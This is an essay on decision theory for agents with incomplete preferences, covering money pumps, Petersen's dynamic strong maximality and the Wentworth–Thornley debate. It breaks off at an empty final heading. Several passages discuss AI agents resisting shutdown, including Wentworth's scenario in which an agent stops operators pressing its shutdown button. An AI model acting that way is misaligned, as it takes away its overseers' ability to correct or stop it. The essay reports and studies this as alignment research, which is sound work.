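# Long-horizon planning by agents with incomplete preferences

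## Incomplete preferences, decision trees and ways of planning

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) chooses, or should choose, among options given its preferences and beliefs. Its standard form, expected utility theory, assigns a number to every outcome and recommends the option with the highest probability-weighted average. This works only if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equally good. Many people have incomplete preferences, and some AI safety researchers would like to build artificial agents that do too.

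An agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of choices, each acceptable on its own, that leads to a result it likes less than another it could have had. Philosophers have proposed rules of choice that prevent this. People disagree about whether an agent that follows those rules also plans well over many steps.

### Preferential gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives the example of Kay, who can go on a six-day beach holiday with her children or take a two-month course in oil painting. She thinks neither is better. She would prefer a seven-day holiday to a six-day one, but she still has no preference between the seven-day holiday and the course. If she had regarded the original two options as exactly equal, she would prefer the seven-day holiday to the course.

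Kay prefers the seven-day holiday (A+) to the six-day one (A), but she can't rank either against the course (B). This is an example of the small-improvement test, which distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. An agent with no preference between two options is indifferent if slightly improving one would make her prefer it, and has a preferential gap if she would still have no preference.

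Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book in defence of expected utility theory, builds the formal definitions on a single relation, "at least as preferred as", written ≽:

- The agent strictly prefers X to Y when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not.
- The agent is indifferent when both hold.
- The agent has a preferential gap when neither holds.

He points out that these definitions alone leave no practical difference between indifference and a gap. If every indifference of an ordinary agent were relabelled as a gap, the agent would choose just as before. The distinction matters because gaps, unlike indifference, survive small changes to the options. He calls a version of an option a souring if it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, and a sweetening if it is certainly better in one such respect and otherwise the same.

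No single utility function can represent a preferential gap. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, which contradicts the person's preference for pepperoni over mushroom. A set of rankings can represent the gap. A completion is a complete preference ordering that keeps all the agent's strict preferences and fills in its gaps. Some completions of Kay's preferences put the painting course above both holidays, some below both, and some in between, but all of them put the seven-day holiday above the six-day one.

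The definition of a preference also matters. Gustafsson defines it as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so an agent's preferences are not incomplete just because nobody has yet thought about some options. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, wants to predict what AI systems will do, so he treats preferences as dispositions to choose. The philosopher Elliott Thornley does the same for artificial agents. On his definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably pick X, and lacks a preference if it would pick randomly.

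Philosophers accept gaps mainly because some values seem to have no common measure. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield imagine someone who can save either their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, in a country that offers free grief counselling only to the relatives of flood victims. The counselling is a small bonus for saving the father, but it is hard to believe that it obliges anyone to save him. Thornley wants gaps for an engineering reason. Under fairly mild conditions, an AI agent with complete preferences will nearly always care when its operators shut it down, and so may resist shutdown or seek it. Exact indifference between a shorter and a longer run would remove the motive, but any small advantage on one side would bring it back, whereas a preferential gap can survive such an advantage. Thornley therefore proposes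 agents that have preferences only between courses of events in which shutdown comes at the same time, with gaps between all the others. Unlike Kay's gap, which would close if the holiday became bad enough, these gaps never close, however good or bad either side becomes.

### Two decision trees

A decision tree is a diagram of the agent's successive choices, the chance events between them, and the final outcomes. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face in the tree. A plan is dominated if the agent strictly prefers the result of another available plan. Otherwise, it is undominated, or maximal. Most of the debate is about two small trees. In both, A− stands for a five-day holiday.

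```
Souring tree
  choice 1:  keep A                 -> A
             swap A for B, then
  choice 2:      keep B             -> B
                 swap B for A-      -> A-

Sweetening tree
  choice 1:  take A                 -> A
             go on, then
  choice 2:      take B             -> B
                 take A+            -> A+
```

Suppose that Kay has booked the six-day holiday and a travel agent offers her a place on the painting course in exchange. She has no preference, so swapping seems acceptable. The agent then offers her a five-day holiday in exchange for the course, and again she has no preference. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with five days when she could have had six by doing nothing. Gustafsson calls this tree the Single-Souring Money Pump. A money pump is a series of trades in which someone ends up paying for something they could have kept for free. The Stanford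 Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a darker version by John Broome, in which Abraham cannot weigh obedience to God against his son's life. He sets out to sacrifice Isaac but turns back at the foot of the mountain. He has saved his son but damaged a trust that he would have preserved by never leaving home.

The problem with Kay's two swaps is that no completion of Kay's preferences supports both, because it would have to rank five days at least as high as six. Any completion that ranks the course above the holidays supports the first swap, and any that ranks the holidays above the course supports the second. The loss can also be repeated. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that swaps A for B, pays ten cents to upgrade B to a slightly better B+, swaps B+ for A, and is then ready to start again.

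The sweetening tree appears in a note in Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Kay can take the six-day holiday now, or go on to a choice between the course and a seven-day holiday. If she takes the six days, she loses nothing she had, but she passes up a plan whose result she prefers. This tree matters because it defeats the obvious defence against souring, which is to give up what she holds only for something she strictly prefers. That rule lets her keep her six days in the souring tree. But suppose the sweetening tree is a series of trades, where Kay is offered the course first and can get the seven-day holiday only if she holds the course. She refuses the course because she doesn't strictly prefer it to the six-day holiday, so she never gets the seven-day one.

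Kay's preferences permit the bad result in both trees but don't require it. She could go through the souring tree repeatedly and, with luck, never lose a day. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing when rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, and non-forcing when rationality never forbids going along but at some step doesn't require it. In his opening example, a job candidate in 1955 prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full one at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges $20 for each exchange of contracts, so after three exchanges the candidate has his original offer back and is $60 poorer. This pump is forcing if he considers each exchange by itself.

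Over a long horizon, though, an agent can't rely on luck to avoid losses. If Kay tosses a coin at each gap, she ends up with five days in one out of four runs of the souring tree, on average. Her chance of getting through ten such trees without a loss is below 6 per cent. So the merely permitted loss is the one to worry about for an agent that makes many choices.

Chance events raise a further difficulty because they make the result of a plan a gamble. Suppose one envelope gives Kay A+ if a fair coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails, while a second gives her B on heads and A on tails. However the coin lands, she has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes. But the first gives her an even chance of A+ or B+, and the second an even chance of A or B. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the first envelope,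 because it gives her the same chances of better things. Bales and colleagues defend a principle that lets her take either, because neither is worse in any state of the world. Which plans count as dominated under uncertainty depends partly on who is right.

### Four ways of choosing over time

An agent's outcome in a decision tree depends on both its preferences and how it plans. The literature distinguishes four approaches to planning, and the souring tree is enough to show how they differ.

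A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. Kay compares six days with the course, then the course with five days. She may accept both swaps without ever comparing five days with six.

A naive chooser considers every plan available in the tree. Kay sees that the plans end in A, B or A−, rules out A− because A is better, and sets off towards either A or B without considering whether she will follow through. Suppose she heads for the painting course. At the second choice, she evaluates the remaining plans afresh. Only B and A− are left, and neither is worse than the other, so she may now choose A−, the five days she ruled out at the start. Petersen's dynamic strong maximality (DSM) fixes this step by breaking such ties according to how the plans ranked at earlier choices.

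In sophisticated choice, the agent reasons from the end of the tree to the beginning. Kay predicts what she will do at the second choice and uses that prediction to make the first. Her gap makes the prediction hard, since she might choose either option. Gustafsson proposes a rule of precaution. If Kay gives up her booking, one possible result (five days) is worse than what she holds and no possible result is better, so she should keep the booking. By the same rule, she should go on in the sweetening tree, where going on might bring seven days and cannot bring anything she likes less than six. Petersen uses a procedure from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the agent works out the tree separately for each thing it might do at the tie and then picks the solution it likes best. Under that procedure, Kay may also swap and keep the course.

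A resolute agent chooses a plan at the outset and carries it out, even when it would not choose the next step if it considered that step in isolation. If Kay is resolute, she either keeps her booking or swaps it for the course and then turns down the second offer because that was her plan. She never ends up with five days. She also never acts against a preference in this tree, because she has no preference between the options at the second choice. In other trees, resoluteness can require an agent to act against its preferences.

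Gustafsson thinks resolute choice is a mistake. Once the six-day holiday has gone, he argues, the fact that Kay could have had it is a sunk cost, and only the options still open should guide her. He calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability. It carries great weight, because with it he can build a tree that forces a loss on a careful agent with gaps. Let A−− be a souring of A−, let B− be a souring of B, and let the agent have gaps between every version of A and every version of B. It starts with A and meets four offers in turn:

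1. Take A− and stop, or go on.
2. Take A−− and stop, or go on.
3. Take B and stop, or go on.
4. Take B− or keep A.

The agent's choices can be worked out backwards from the fourth offer, where it might either take B− or refuse and keep A. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and cannot bring anything it prefers to B, so it takes B as a precaution. The second offer is then in effect a choice between A−− and B, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks A−− and cannot bring anything the agent prefers to A−. So the agent takes A−, although it would have kept A by refusing every offer.

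The agent is vulnerable because it looks ahead. A myopic agent would refuse the first two offers, since it holds A and both are worse, but a sophisticated agent pays because it cannot rely on its own later choices. If it could trust itself to follow a plan to keep A whenever it has no preference against doing so, the argument would fail at the fourth offer. Gustafsson grants this, so his case for complete preferences depends on showing that nothing can rationally bind the agent to such a plan. For someone designing an artificial agent, it may matter more whether the agent reliably sticks to plans than whether doing so is rational.

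### Three standards of competence

Writers on this topic switch freely between different criticisms of an agent. Thornley, in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, notes that some frame the argument in terms of dominated strategies and others in terms of exploitation or money-pumping. These criticisms are not equivalent, and both differ from the criticism that the agent gets little done.

The least demanding standard is avoiding sure losses. An agent meets it if no series of offers can force it, given its own preferences, to end up worse off than necessary. Bales examines an argument that sufficiently advanced AI will meet at least this standard, because developers will work hard to make their systems competent and being exploitable makes a system less competent.

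Choosing undominated plans is a stricter requirement than avoiding forced losses. The agent must also avoid losses that its preferences permit but don't force, and must not pass up sure gains. Petersen calls this opportunism, and it entails avoiding forced losses. Kay is opportunistic if she never ends up with five days in the souring tree or six in the sweetening tree.

An agent can also be tested on how much it achieves in a realistic environment, where it has limited time, memory and computing power and may have misunderstood the world. Opportunism does not guarantee success on this test, because the wider an agent's preferential gaps are, the fewer plans it counts as dominated. If Kay also had a gap between the painting course and two months of staring at the wall, staring at the wall could be an undominated plan. Success does not require perfect opportunism either, since many effective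 people have at some point paid for something they could have kept for free.

DSM and resolute choice are meant to lead agents to undominated plans. It is an open question whether an agent that chooses such plans and keeps its preferential gaps will also achieve much when its plans have many steps.

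## The case that planning ahead makes incomplete preferences workable

When Kay ends up with a five-day holiday, she has accepted at her second choice something she ruled out at her first. Sami Petersen proposes that the first judgement should stand. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen disputes Wentworth and Lorell's argument that agents with preferential gaps play dominated strategies, and sets out to prove that the right choice rule makes such an agent opportunistic and lets it keep its gaps. The rule builds on an earlier one by the philosopher Richard Bradley, which covers a single choice from a set of options.

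### Strong maximality

Economists usually define a rational choice as an optimal one, meaning an option that the agent finds at least as preferred as every other. This fails as soon as there is a gap. Neither the six-day holiday nor the painting course is optimal for Kay, so she would have no permissible choice at all. The usual repair is maximality, which permits any undominated option. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that maximality permits slightly too much. His own rule, strong maximality, works by elimination:

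1. Remove every option to which the agent strictly prefers some other option in the set.
2. Remove every remaining option that the agent regards as exactly as good as one already removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to remove.

Whatever is left is permissible. Bradley's example is a teacher who knows her students' abilities only as ranges of marks.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
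| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher puts one student ahead of another in a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and their English ranges overlap, so she ranks Ann above Bob. Bob is clearly better than Carol at English and clearly worse at maths, so she ranks them level. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked.

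Suppose the teacher has one prize to give. Step 1 eliminates Bob, because the teacher ranks Ann above him. Step 2 eliminates Carol, because she is level with Bob, which leaves only Ann. Under ordinary maximality Carol would still be eligible, since the teacher ranks nobody above her. Bradley finds this hard to accept, because the teacher could then give the prize to Carol but not to Bob while regarding the two as equals.

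Bradley thinks the teacher may infer that Ann is better than Carol but needn't, given how little she knows about how the two compare. Transitivity, the usual requirement that rankings carry over along a chain, would oblige her to draw the inference. In its place Bradley asks for Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. An agent is Suzumura consistent if its preferences contain no circle in which each option is at least as preferred as the next and at least one is strictly preferred to the next. Kay and the teacher pass this test, but the job candidate who loses $60 to the dean fails it because his three strict preferences form a circle.

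Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, strong maximality always permits at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. Suzumura had shown that preferences have a completion if and only if they meet this same condition. So an agent with incomplete preferences can always use the rule as long as its preferences have a completion.

Kay's preferences are transitive, so step 2 never removes anything and "strongly maximal" means the same as "undominated". The difference matters only for agents like the teacher.

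### The two clauses of DSM

Strong maximality by itself doesn't protect Kay, since both the course and the five-day holiday pass at the second choice in the souring tree. Petersen therefore applies the rule to plans and adds a second clause. Under dynamic strong maximality (DSM), a plan is permissible at a given choice if and only if:

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans available at that choice, and
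- (b) no other plan that is strongly maximal there was more choiceworthy than it at an earlier choice.

"More choiceworthy" here has to mean that the other plan was strongly maximal at the earlier choice and this one was not. If it meant "strictly preferred", clause (b) would have no effect in Kay's case, because she has never preferred the course to the five-day holiday. Clause (b) compares each plan with all the options available at the earlier choice, and the results can differ even when the agent has no preference between the two plans.

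Here is how the rule applies at each choice in the two basic trees, with each plan named by its result. As before, A is the six-day holiday, A− the five-day one, A+ the seven-day one, and B the course.

| Tree | Choice | Plans available | Left after (a) | Left after (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souring | 1 | A, B, A− | A, B | A, B |
| Souring | 2 | B, A− | B, A− | B |
| Sweetening | 1 | A, B, A+ | B, A+ | B, A+ |
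| Sweetening | 2 | B, A+ | B, A+ | B, A+ |

At the first choice in the souring tree, clause (a) rules out swapping twice, but Kay may keep her booking or swap it for the course. If she swaps, then at the second choice clause (a) no longer separates the course from the five-day holiday. Clause (b) does, because the course was acceptable at the first choice and the five-day holiday wasn't, so she turns down the second offer.

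In the sweetening tree, clause (a) rules out taking the six days, because going on can bring seven. Both remaining plans begin by going on, so she goes on. At the second choice she may take either the course or the seven days. Clause (b) makes no difference, since both plans were acceptable before. The same reasoning solves the version with trades, where she never reached the seven days because she swapped only for something strictly better. Under DSM she judges the first trade by the plans it belongs to, and accepts it.

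DSM also keeps the agent from paying needlessly in Gustafsson's four-offer tree, where an agent starts with A and pays to avoid its own later choices. The plans available at the first offer end in A−, A−−, B, B− or A, and only those ending in A or B are strongly maximal. An agent that refuses the first three offers then chooses between B− and A. It has no preference between them, but clause (b) rules out B− because B was available earlier. The agent can therefore count on keeping A at the end, so it has no reason to pay at the first offer to avoid the later choices.

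Gustafsson would reject this solution. Under DSM, someone who never had a holiday booked and is offered the course or five days may take either. Kay faces the same two options at her second choice but may take only the course. Gustafsson's principle of Decision-Tree Separability forbids this difference, since neither of them can get the six-day holiday. Petersen replies that DSM never makes an agent choose against its preferences. Kay doesn't mind whether she gets the course or five days, so by her own lights at that moment she loses nothing by choosing on the basis of the earlier comparison. This makes DSM easier to defend than a resolute plan that the agent would by then rather drop. But someone who thinks that options no longer available never give an agent a reason to choose one way or another will still object.

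### What Petersen proves

Petersen examines what happens under each of the standard approaches to planning, without taking a side on which one a rational agent should use. All the results in this table assume Suzumura consistency.

| How the agent plans | Rule | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice at a time | Strong maximality | Certainty | Nobody can force it into a loss, though it may stumble into one |
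| Naive choice | DSM | Certainty | It can reach every strongly maximal outcome and no others |
| Naive choice | DSM | Chance events whose probabilities don't depend on later plans | A plan is acceptable later exactly when it was acceptable before |
| Backward induction | Strong maximality | Certainty | No guarantee |
| Backward induction | DSM | Certainty | It reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
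| Backward induction | DSM | Chance events of any kind | A plan is acceptable later exactly when it was acceptable before |

The result for naive choice under certainty rests on a property Bradley calls Set Contraction. If an option is permissible in a large set, it is also permissible in any smaller set that contains it, because removing other options can't create new grounds for eliminating it. Suppose the agent starts on a plan that is strongly maximal. Fewer plans are available at each later choice, so by Set Contraction its plan remains strongly maximal. Other plans may have become strongly maximal in the meantime, as the five-day holiday did when the six-day one disappeared. But clause (b) rules them out, because the agent's own plan was strongly maximal at the start and they weren't. So the agent can reconsider at every step and still never finish anywhere it would have ruled out at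 the start, which is opportunism.

The rule is also no stricter than necessary. Every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start remains open to the agent, so Kay may still end up with either the six days or the course in the souring tree. Petersen takes this as evidence that DSM doesn't implicitly complete the agent's preferences. Wentworth disagrees, arguing that once an agent has picked a plan, it will act as if it had complete preferences.

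Backward induction, the method of the sophisticated chooser, needs more care. In Kay's souring tree, plain strong maximality is enough if she handles the tie by Rabinowicz's procedure. The same combination can fail for an agent like Bradley's teacher. Suppose she must first decide whether to give Ann the prize and, if she doesn't, then choose between Bob and Carol. Bob and Carol are tied, so she might pick either. If she would pick Bob, she should give the prize to Ann now. If she would pick Carol, she may either give Ann the prize or pass her over, because she hasn't ranked Ann and Carol. The procedure therefore permits passing over Ann and then choosing Carol, although strong maximality applied to all three students permits only Ann.

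The failure occurs because Bob dropped out too early. The only thing that counted against Carol was that she is level with Bob, who is worse than Ann, but the teacher never compares all three together. Petersen traces the failure to strong maximality's lack of a property called Set Expansion. A rule has this property if, whenever it permits two options in a small set and one of them in a larger set, it permits the other in the larger set too. Ann and Carol are both permissible when they are the only candidates, but adding Bob makes Carol impermissible. Under DSM, the teacher tests each plan against all the plans available at the first choice, including the one that gives Bob the prize, so she rules Carol out.

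Petersen omits a proof for resolute choice because a resolute agent, by construction, never carries out a plan that it would earlier have rejected.

Petersen (2024) presented the same results in more general terms in a talk at Oxford's Department of Economics: ordinary maximality with backward induction does not guarantee consistency over time, even when preferences contain no cycles, but another rule does, even without transitivity. The work has since become a journal article, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, which Petersen lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the article characterises the most permissive preference-based choice rule for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

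### When plans are gambles

When the tree includes chance events, the agent has to compare plans with uncertain results. Petersen uses a theorem of Bradley's under which a set of value functions represents an agent with gaps. The agent weakly prefers one plan to another when every function in the set gives the first plan at least as high an expected value. If the functions disagree, the agent has a gap. This settles the two-envelope case in favour of Francis and Gustafsson. No matter how Kay values holidays against painting, an even chance of A+ or B+ has a higher expected value than an even chance of A or B, so on this approach she must prefer the first envelope.

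The proof for naive choice needs three assumptions. First, the agent values a plan at a chance event by averaging over what might happen, given what it would do in each case. Second, its ranking of any two plans stays the same as it moves through the decision tree. Third, the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after the event.

The last assumption holds for most ordinary risks. The weather on Kay's holiday, for example, doesn't depend on what she would do if it rained. The assumption fails when someone predicts the agent's behaviour and acts on the prediction. In one version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a transparent box only if it expects the agent, on seeing the money, to leave behind a smaller sum in a second box. Before the agent looks, it has reason to plan to leave the small sum, because the plan makes the large one more likely.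 Once it has looked, the large sum is either there or not, and a naive chooser sees no reason to leave anything behind. Petersen points out that this problem comes from naive choice and that agents with complete preferences have it too.

Petersen can drop the assumption by using backward induction. The agent then considers only plans that it would carry out, so its earlier and later judgements agree even when a predictor is involved. However, the guarantee covers only those plans. If the agent would abandon the best plan halfway, backward induction rules that plan out.

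Uncertainty also weakens what it means to choose an undominated plan, as a small change to the souring tree shows. Suppose that Kay values holidays at one point per day, and that the painting course is worth somewhere between three and nine points, though she can't say where. She thinks there is an even chance that, if she swaps her booking for the course, the travel agent will come back and offer her five days for it. Writing c for the value of the course, she has three plans:

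- Keep the booking, which is worth 6.
- Swap, and refuse the second offer if it comes, which is worth c.
- Swap, and accept the second offer if it comes, which is worth (c + 5)/2.

The last plan is the one that can leave her with five days. If c is 9, it is worth 7, which is more than keeping the booking. If c is 3, it is worth 4, which is more than swapping and refusing. One of the other plans is always better, whatever the course is worth, but neither is better at every value of c. The last plan is therefore undominated, and DSM permits it. Clause (b) doesn't rule it out either, because the plan was already acceptable at the start.

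This doesn't make any of Petersen's theorems false. Kay isn't accepting a sure loss, since the second offer might never come. If she is more than 75 per cent confident that it will, keeping the booking beats the risky plan at every value of c, and DSM rules the plan out. DSM also rules it out if she can toss a coin to decide between keeping the booking and swapping for good, because that gives her (c + 6)/2, half a point better than the plan whatever the course is worth. But if an agent's decision tree leaves out the coin, the agent can follow DSM perfectly in an uncertain world and still end up with the result the rule was meant to prevent.

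### Trees of any size

The examples so far have at most four choices. Wentworth suspects this is why gaps look harmless. Using a small tree tacitly assumes that most trades will never come up. He expects the examples to matter much less in a larger world, where there are many more chances to trade one thing for another.

In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen replies that none of the proofs depend on the size of the decision tree. They hold for any finite number of choices and options and for any probabilities the agent assigns. If a tree faithfully represents the agent's problem and the agent applies the rule to it, the results follow. The argument from Set Contraction supports this, because the step from one choice to the next is the same however many choices there are.

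Over long horizons, planning ahead is a large improvement on tossing a coin at every gap in preferences. If Kay tossed coins, she would very probably lose a day somewhere in ten souring trees. Suppose instead that she treats all ten as one long tree and cares about each result separately. Any plan that gives her five days in a place is then worse than the same plan with six days there, so she never loses a day.

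The agent must treat its successive choices as one tree, though, as another of Petersen's examples shows when put in Kay's terms. This summer she can have a six-day holiday (A) or a slightly improved painting course (B+). Next summer she can have a seven-day holiday (A+) or the ordinary course (B). If she considers each summer separately, she may choose anything, including the six-day holiday this year and the ordinary course next year. But taking the improved course first and the seven-day holiday second would also give her one holiday and one course, each of them better. If the order doesn't matter to her, the first plan is dominated, which she can see only by comparing plans for both summers together. So Petersen's reply to Wentworth is right about large trees, but it doesn't cover an agent that splits a large tree into small ones and plans for each separately.

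Agents are also sometimes mistaken about the decision tree they face. Petersen argues that the mistakes they still make are then due to what they know, not to gaps in their preferences. Suppose Kay is in the sweetening tree but believes that going on leads only to the course. DSM permits her to take the six-day holiday. If she takes it and then learns that she could have had seven days, she will regret her choice. But someone who regarded six days and the course as exactly equal could make the same choice and would regret it in the same way. On Petersen's view, agents with complete preferences make mistakes in the same kinds of situation, and no choice rule can prevent mistakes caused by missing information.

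This argument is persuasive within its limits, but it requires transitive preferences. Petersen concedes that an agent whose preferences are merely Suzumura consistent can discover a new option and find that it has made a mistake no agent with complete preferences would have made. An extended rule, Global-DSM, covers agents that come across options they had never thought of. The argument also concerns only whether the agent could have chosen better given what it knew. Two agents can both meet that standard while one gets far less done.

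### What the theorems take for granted

The results apply to an agent that has a decision tree with finitely many choices and outcomes, or at least beliefs about which such tree it is in. The agent must also be able to compare any two plans in the tree and tell whether it prefers one, regards them as equal or has a gap between them. The number of plans may be very large, since twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row allow more than a million sequences of answers.

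The agent also needs some record of its earlier comparisons. At her second choice, Kay has to know that six days were once available, or at least that she ruled five days out, because she can't work out which option to refuse from the course and the five-day holiday alone. Her preferences also have to stay the same. If they change, her earlier ranking is a poor guide to what she wants now.

These conditions don't determine which undominated plan an agent picks. Bradley points out that preferences can explain why someone didn't choose certain options, but usually not why she chose the one she did. To explain her choice, he thinks, we have to look at other things, such as how the options were presented or what the local customs are. The same is true of a DSM agent, which satisfies the theorems whether it always follows the first acceptable plan on its list or tosses a coin. It may also change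 its mind. If Kay has set off towards the painting course and the six-day holiday is still available, she may switch to it, because both were acceptable from the start.

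## The case that a competent planner ends up acting as if its preferences were complete

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth, David Lorell and Jeremy Gillen doubt that a capable agent would keep its preferential gaps in any sense that matters. Either the agent does worse than it could by its own standards, which gives it a reason to fill the gaps, or it plans so well that its behaviour no longer shows them. Wentworth had earlier argued that a market of traders can avoid every sure loss without having complete preferences as a whole. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed Wentworth's mind by pointing out that the traders could sign contracts with one another.

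### A contract about pizza

*Why Not Subagents?* presents the argument through an example in which the traders are John Wentworth and David Lorell, who wrote it. They have to share a pizza, and they value the toppings as follows:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David get a few offers to swap their pizza for another one, chosen at random, and either can veto a swap. Considered as a single agent, the pair prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the two. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

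John and David could sign a contract before any offers arrive. John would give up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David would give up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair would then have a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. But David may not want to sign if pepperoni offers are much more common than anchovy offers, because he would lose a lot of anchovy and get little of it back.

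Wentworth and Lorell solve this by choosing at random, when the contract is signed, which vetoes lapse. Suppose the pair will get only one offer. There is a 10 per cent chance that they hold mushroom and are offered anchovy, and a 30 per cent chance that they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one third. The chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same, because it gains 10 percentage points from the first trade and loses 10 from the second. Overall, 10 points move from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them prefer.

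The same trick is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Kay has such a trio in the seven-day holiday, the six-day holiday and the painting course. Wentworth and Lorell show that if an agent has no such trio, its options fall into tiers. The agent has no preference between options in the same tier and always prefers an option in a higher tier to one in a lower tier, so numbering the tiers gives it a utility function. They conclude that an agent either can do better by filling the gaps in its preferences or already behaves like a utility maximiser. A single agent has nobody to sign a contract with, but it could commit itself in advance or change its own preferences, or a designer or training process could change them.

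They offer this as the core of an argument rather than a rigorous proof, and mention several weak points. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that suit them both, though they could then bet with each other. The agent also gains nothing if one of the swaps can never happen, for example because an earlier choice was irreversible. Wentworth accepts that the agent would then be indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them.

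### Agents that look ahead

Thornley and Petersen both reply that the pair lose out because of the rule they follow, not because of the gaps in their preferences. The pair consider one swap at a time and refuse any pizza that they don't jointly prefer to the one they hold. The same rule kept Kay from getting her seven-day holiday by way of the painting course.

Thornley suggests a different rule, Caprice. An agent should never make a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. If John and David can see that anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, then under Caprice they should accept the anchovy, so they don't need a contract.

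Wentworth objects that the pair don't know which offers they will get. Thornley replies that they can treat the uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose there is an even chance that an offer of pepperoni will follow, and that they would accept it with probability p. Taking anchovy now would give them pepperoni with probability 0.5p and anchovy otherwise. If they prefer this gamble to mushroom, they take it. If they have a gap between the two, neither choice is dominated. An agent that doesn't foresee the offer may well miss out, but it won't know that it has, so Thornley thinks the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

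The designer and the training process are harder to answer, because they can see losses that the agent can't. Thornley grants that a designer who looks ahead can sometimes improve a short-sighted agent by filling its gaps. But he shows that this works only if the designer expects some trades more than others. Imagine a short-sighted Kay who is equally likely to face the sweetening tree or its mirror image, where she can take the painting course now or go on to a choice between the six-day holiday and an improved course. In either tree she thinks only about the six-day holiday and the ordinary course, and she picks the holiday with probability p. In the sweetening tree she loses out if she picks the holiday, and in the mirror image she loses out if she picks the course. Her overall chance of losing out is

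0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is, so giving her a fixed preference doesn't help. If the sweetening tree has a probability of 0.6, making her always pick the course reduces the chance to 0.4. To get it any lower, the designer has to make her look ahead, and once she does, she can avoid the loss with her gaps intact.

So the pizza argument gives a designer some reason to complete the preferences of an agent that can't plan, but it gives an agent that can plan no reason to complete its own. Thornley admits a related problem, which he calls a serious limitation. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist any change that would reverse the preference, because it would then choose what it now likes less. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason to resist a change that fills the gap. It may therefore let its gaps be filled, or fill them itself for some trivial benefit.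 Thornley suggests training agents to value keeping their present pattern of preferences, but says he wouldn't want to rely on that.

### The objection to DSM itself

Gillen at first argued that a Caprice agent would pay to complete its preferences. He withdrew the argument after realising he had misread the Caprice rule. On his new reading, the agent picks one of its best plans at the start and carries it out, so it would gain nothing by changing its preferences. But he could then no longer see how its behaviour differed from that of an agent with complete preferences.

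Wentworth makes a similar objection to DSM in the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen calls the gradual filling of an agent's preference gaps trammelling, and had argued that following DSM wouldn't cause it as long as the agent knows what decision tree it is in. The argument uses a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay to water, because it could just as well have set off the other way. Petersen cares about which plans were permissible at the start, and the mule's choice of one doesn't change that.

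Wentworth thinks this merely "frontloads all the trammelling". If someone builds an AI agent with a gap between plans in which its shutdown button gets pressed and plans in which it doesn't, they want to know what the agent will do once it is running. If it happens to pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, it may then stop its operators from pressing it, just as if it had preferred that all along. The operators are no safer because the agent could have picked a different plan. Gillen concludes that if an agent with complete preferences could have produced the same behaviour, "then let's just build that complete agent".

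In a tree without chance events, a complete set of preferences could always have produced a competent planner's behaviour if the planner's own preferences are transitive, because every undominated outcome ranks first in at least one completion of those preferences. There are exceptions in trees with chance events. For example, Kay's risky plan in the uncertain version of the souring tree is undominated, but no completion ranks it first. Someone who saw her make both swaps there could tell that she wasn't maximising expected utility with a fixed set of values.

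This exception doesn't help the defenders of gaps much, because a coin toss between Kay's other plans is enough to rule out the risky one. More generally, in a finite problem where an agent can randomise freely, every undominated plan is the best one according to some weighted average of the agent's value functions, and that average is itself a completion. So Wentworth and Gillen are right about any single plan, provided the agent plans for everything at once and can randomise freely.

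### What changing menus reveal

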